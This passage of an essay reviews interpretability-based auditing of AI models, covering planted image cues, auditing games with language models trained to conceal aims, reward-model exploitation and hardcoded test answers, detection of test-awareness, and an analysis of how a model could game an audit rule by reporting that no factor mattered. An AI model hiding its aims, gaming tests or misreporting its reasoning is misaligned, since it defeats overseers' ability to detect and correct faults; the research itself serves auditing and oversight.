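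To show a fault, the auditor needs the mechanism they cite to be real, but the explanation can leave out most of the model. If adding the tag changes the diagnosis, that finding holds whatever else the network does. The main risk is citing a mechanism that isn't there. Random-network controls can expose explanations of things the model never learned, but a faithfulness score can still rank a worse circuit above a better one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of measuring the wrong thing, in which researchers read a concept off a network's activations and report this as evidence that the network computes it. A probe that seems to detect deception may only be detecting text about deception.

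An audit can rule out a fault only if the explanation omits nothing relevant. Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone whose postcode or first name suggests a certain ethnic group, and for one applicant both do. Deleting either one leaves the decision unchanged, so testing them separately wrongly suggests that the model uses neither. An explanation proven sufficient can still omit the name, because the postcode guarantees rejection whatever the name is. Only deleting both together reveals their effect, and an application with 30 features has 435 pairs to try.

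Networks have internal backups, which are components that take over when others are removed. The original completeness criterion for circuits was meant to catch these backups, but many later papers use a weaker version. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores don't test for backups either. The usual scores are therefore least informative when an auditor wants to say that something is absent. Developers can also build a model to look harmless under explanations that rely on perturbed inputs.

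### Planted cues in images

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a fault in a model and checking whether people find it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on this cue if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the marked class. For a clean classifier, the figure had to be below 10%.

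They then compared each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These are the SSIM values, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier relies on tag | Hand X-rays, clean classifier | Dogs, classifier relies on tag | Dogs, clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
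| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor needs a high value for the classifier that relies on the tag and a low value for the clean one. On the dog photographs the two values were nearly equal, and the gradient's maps matched the ideal map better for the classifier that ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but it also marked the tag most strongly for the clean classifiers, and it had failed the weight randomisation test in 2018. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

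In these comparisons the tester knows which cue to look for, as in a 2020 study by Adebayo and others that found some methods useful. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may see only untagged images, and no map of such an image can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of tag-reliant and clean classifiers on untagged images. Similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. The lower values seem to fit this conclusion poorly, since on the scale they used such values mean that the maps looked rather different. But noise could produce such differences, and an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown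 cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations. Among participants who were not warned about such cues, it fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. Among those who were warned, it fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts the user names. The explanations made participants more doubtful, but participants rejected the classifier only when they had been warned and could test for the suspected cue.

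### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to hide a behaviour and challenge auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in its reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and concealed this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the aim.

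Human auditors can't repeat the same game, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and passing off hardcoded answers to programming tests as real solutions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

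| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

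None of the three best tools accesses the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations averaged 46.9% success on the easiest targets, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

Useful evidence didn't always help the agent. For the model that hardcodes test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering, which is meant to make answers more honest by adding a vector to the activations, often made models admit to faults they didn't have. The agent then pursued these false leads.

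Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that did well in separate tests of their output didn't improve the investigation, which they call a "tool-to-agent gap". Researchers usually compute faithfulness scores apart from any investigation, so a good score may not predict usefulness either. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study didn't measure the tools' faithfulness.

The success rates also imply that a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides some behaviour, and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds such behaviours 58% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest type of target, the chance falls only to about 8%. A real calculation would also need the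 tool's false-alarm rate, which the benchmark can't provide because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These success rates apply to real audits only if planted behaviours are as hard to find as those that arise on their own. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four tools.

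Detection still depended heavily on how the quirk was trained into the model. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% when the model had learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of another model that had it, and 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Auditors therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on one kind of planted quirk will hold for another, let alone for a fault that arose naturally. The quirks were benign and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

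In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when explaining a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B gave a function's return values as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims from the transcript, either alone or with one of three tools that read activations. No tool improved Opus's predictions on either of the two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus as the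 judge.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they leave traces unrelated to the prompt. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, that word stands out when it is active during an unrelated conversation. A natural cause is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, and the tools' output rarely includes an explanation of how it relates to the behaviour. In an analysis of one of the tools, only 0.6% of the true claims came with output containing a statement that one thing caused the other.

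This result is discouraging for using interpretability tools to explain ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about hidden aims. The cause here was in the prompt, where Opus could see it without a tool. A hidden aim would not be in the prompt, so reading activations might add more. A hidden aim could also be spread through the network in a way that a planted quirk is not, and neither study settles which of these differences matters more.

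### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Developers already use these tools on questions that have no known answers to check against. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, describe their use in two of the company's system cards (reports on tests of a new model), one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and one for Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026. The questions include whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, and whether it was thinking about how its answer would be graded. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards present most examples with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

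The caveats are appropriate, but their importance depends on the claim. If a tool's output suggests that a model suspected it was being tested, the developer can investigate further and will lose only time if the suggestion was wrong. If the developer instead argues that the model's good behaviour was genuine because the tool detected no such suspicion, the argument depends on the tool not having missed it.

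### Descriptions of activations in plain English

One tool for such questions is the natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

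$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. For three Claude models, it was about 0.6 to 0.8.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains it. They imagine a description with two parts. The first gives the words that activate the state (apologetic ones such as "sorry"), and the second gives the state's purpose (the model has decided to break bad news gently). If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move the reconstruction away from the target.

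An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this. They deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error most, but deleting false claims on a related subject increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The experiment covered claims about the text, which a reader can check against the transcript, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

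Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise checking the descriptions by means other than the score, which they don't treat as proof. In one case, a model was writing a couplet, and the description mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. An auditing agent with this tool also found the hidden aim in the model from the 2025 auditing game without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not made possible.

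Researchers checked a measure of a model's awareness of being tested by comparing test and deployment transcripts, steering the model towards and away from awareness, and making the prompts more realistic. The measured awareness changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. That state could represent artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's formatting instead of a belief about being tested.

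They propose three conditions for using such descriptions:

- Independence: test a sample of the claims about what a state does by changing the state and observing the model.
- Reference: report what identifies the state separately from what the state supposedly does.
- Stakes: publish the rate of invented details, and in an audit, require a claim to pass an intervention check before it enters the record.

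The critique of the score is convincing, but Šekrst and Geld go too far when they say that independent checks are unavailable for the behaviours that matter most. Their first condition describes such a check. An auditor can suppress the supposed awareness and see whether the model behaves worse, without knowing whether the state counts as a belief. If the model does behave worse, the test results made it look better than it is.

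When the descriptions don't mention an aim, no similar check can show that the model lacks it. Each of these autoencoders reads a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and even there the descriptions fail to recover 20% to 40% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators may clear a model because the descriptions don't mention a problem.

### Checking only what the model reports

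Auditors can't check everything, so they have to decide where to look. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, another October paper, studied what happens when they look mainly where the explanation points. A model reports how much each factor influenced its answer. The auditor replaces a factor n times and records how often the answer changes. If factor j really changes the answer with probability Δ_j and the model reports p_j, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

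$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1 - \Delta_j)}{n}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which penalizes even honest reports. If checks go to factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid this penalty by reporting that no factor mattered.

Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time, and an auditor checks one of them with three replacements. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Reporting zero for both factors leads to no check and no penalty. Zhang and colleagues propose assigning some checks regardless of the report, and they recommend using 10% of the budget for this. In their simulations, this made about 98% of reports truthful, compared with 63% when all checks depended on the report.

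In the two-factor example, it isn't enough for 10% of the checks to ignore the report. If a share α ignores it, the expected penalty for claiming that nothing mattered is α × (0.25 + 0.083), which exceeds the honest report's penalty of 0.083 only when α is above 25%. Zhang and colleagues estimated each influence from three replacements, so the estimate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The noise term is zero when an influence is 0 or 1, which may be why a small share worked well for them. In their example about a hiring decision, every influence is 0 or 1, so an honest report incurs no penalty and the model gains nothing by hiding factors.

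The evidence that real models exploit such rules is limited. Five commercial models almost always chose the report with the highest expected payoff when the prompt listed the payoffs, but this shows little more than an ability to find the largest value in a table. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted much less.

The advice is still sound for models that have no incentive to hide anything, because an explanation can omit a factor by mistake. Many chain-of-thought tests also examine only the steps that the model wrote down. But random checks need many inputs. If 2 of 20 checks are random and there are 100 factors, the random checks have a 2% chance of reaching a particular omitted factor on each input, so reaching it with 95% probability takes about 150 inputs. And because these checks replace one factor at a time, they would miss the postcode and the first name in the hiring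 example even if the auditor repeated the checks indefinitely.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a faithfulness score

Even when metrics disagree about which explanation is faithful, an explanation can lead auditors to evidence that stands without it. Rejecting all explanations as evidence because the metrics disagree is therefore too strict for positive findings. In one of the *AuditBench* models, sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led an auditing agent to question the model about legislation until the model's bias against AI regulation became obvious. The agent identified this bias in 8 of 16 runs with the features and in 1 of 16 without them. The evidence was the model's answers, so the finding did not depend on whether the features were faithful.

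The tool may not be needed even to suggest where to look. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. They report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. One of the four, planning rhymes in advance, had been public since 2025, so Opus may already have read about it.

Agreement between tools adds support for a finding if their errors are independent. Two tools that each raise a false alarm 10% of the time would then both do so in only 1% of cases. But if both read the same activations and make the same mistakes, they could still both raise a false alarm in 10% of cases. Combining different kinds of evidence is safer. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for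 a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, a fault that anyone could confirm by reading the data.

Agreement between tools is much less useful for showing that an aim is absent, since several tools may find nothing because the aim is well hidden. It is easier to support a narrower claim, such as that an applicant's sex rarely affects the model's decision. To test this, an auditor could change the applicant's sex, together with every feature that might reveal it, in 459 randomly chosen applications. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 99% confident that such changes would alter at most 1% of decisions on similar applications. This test requires no explanation of the model, but the auditor must know which features to change and have a representative sample. The auditor may have neither if the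 aim appears only in rare situations.
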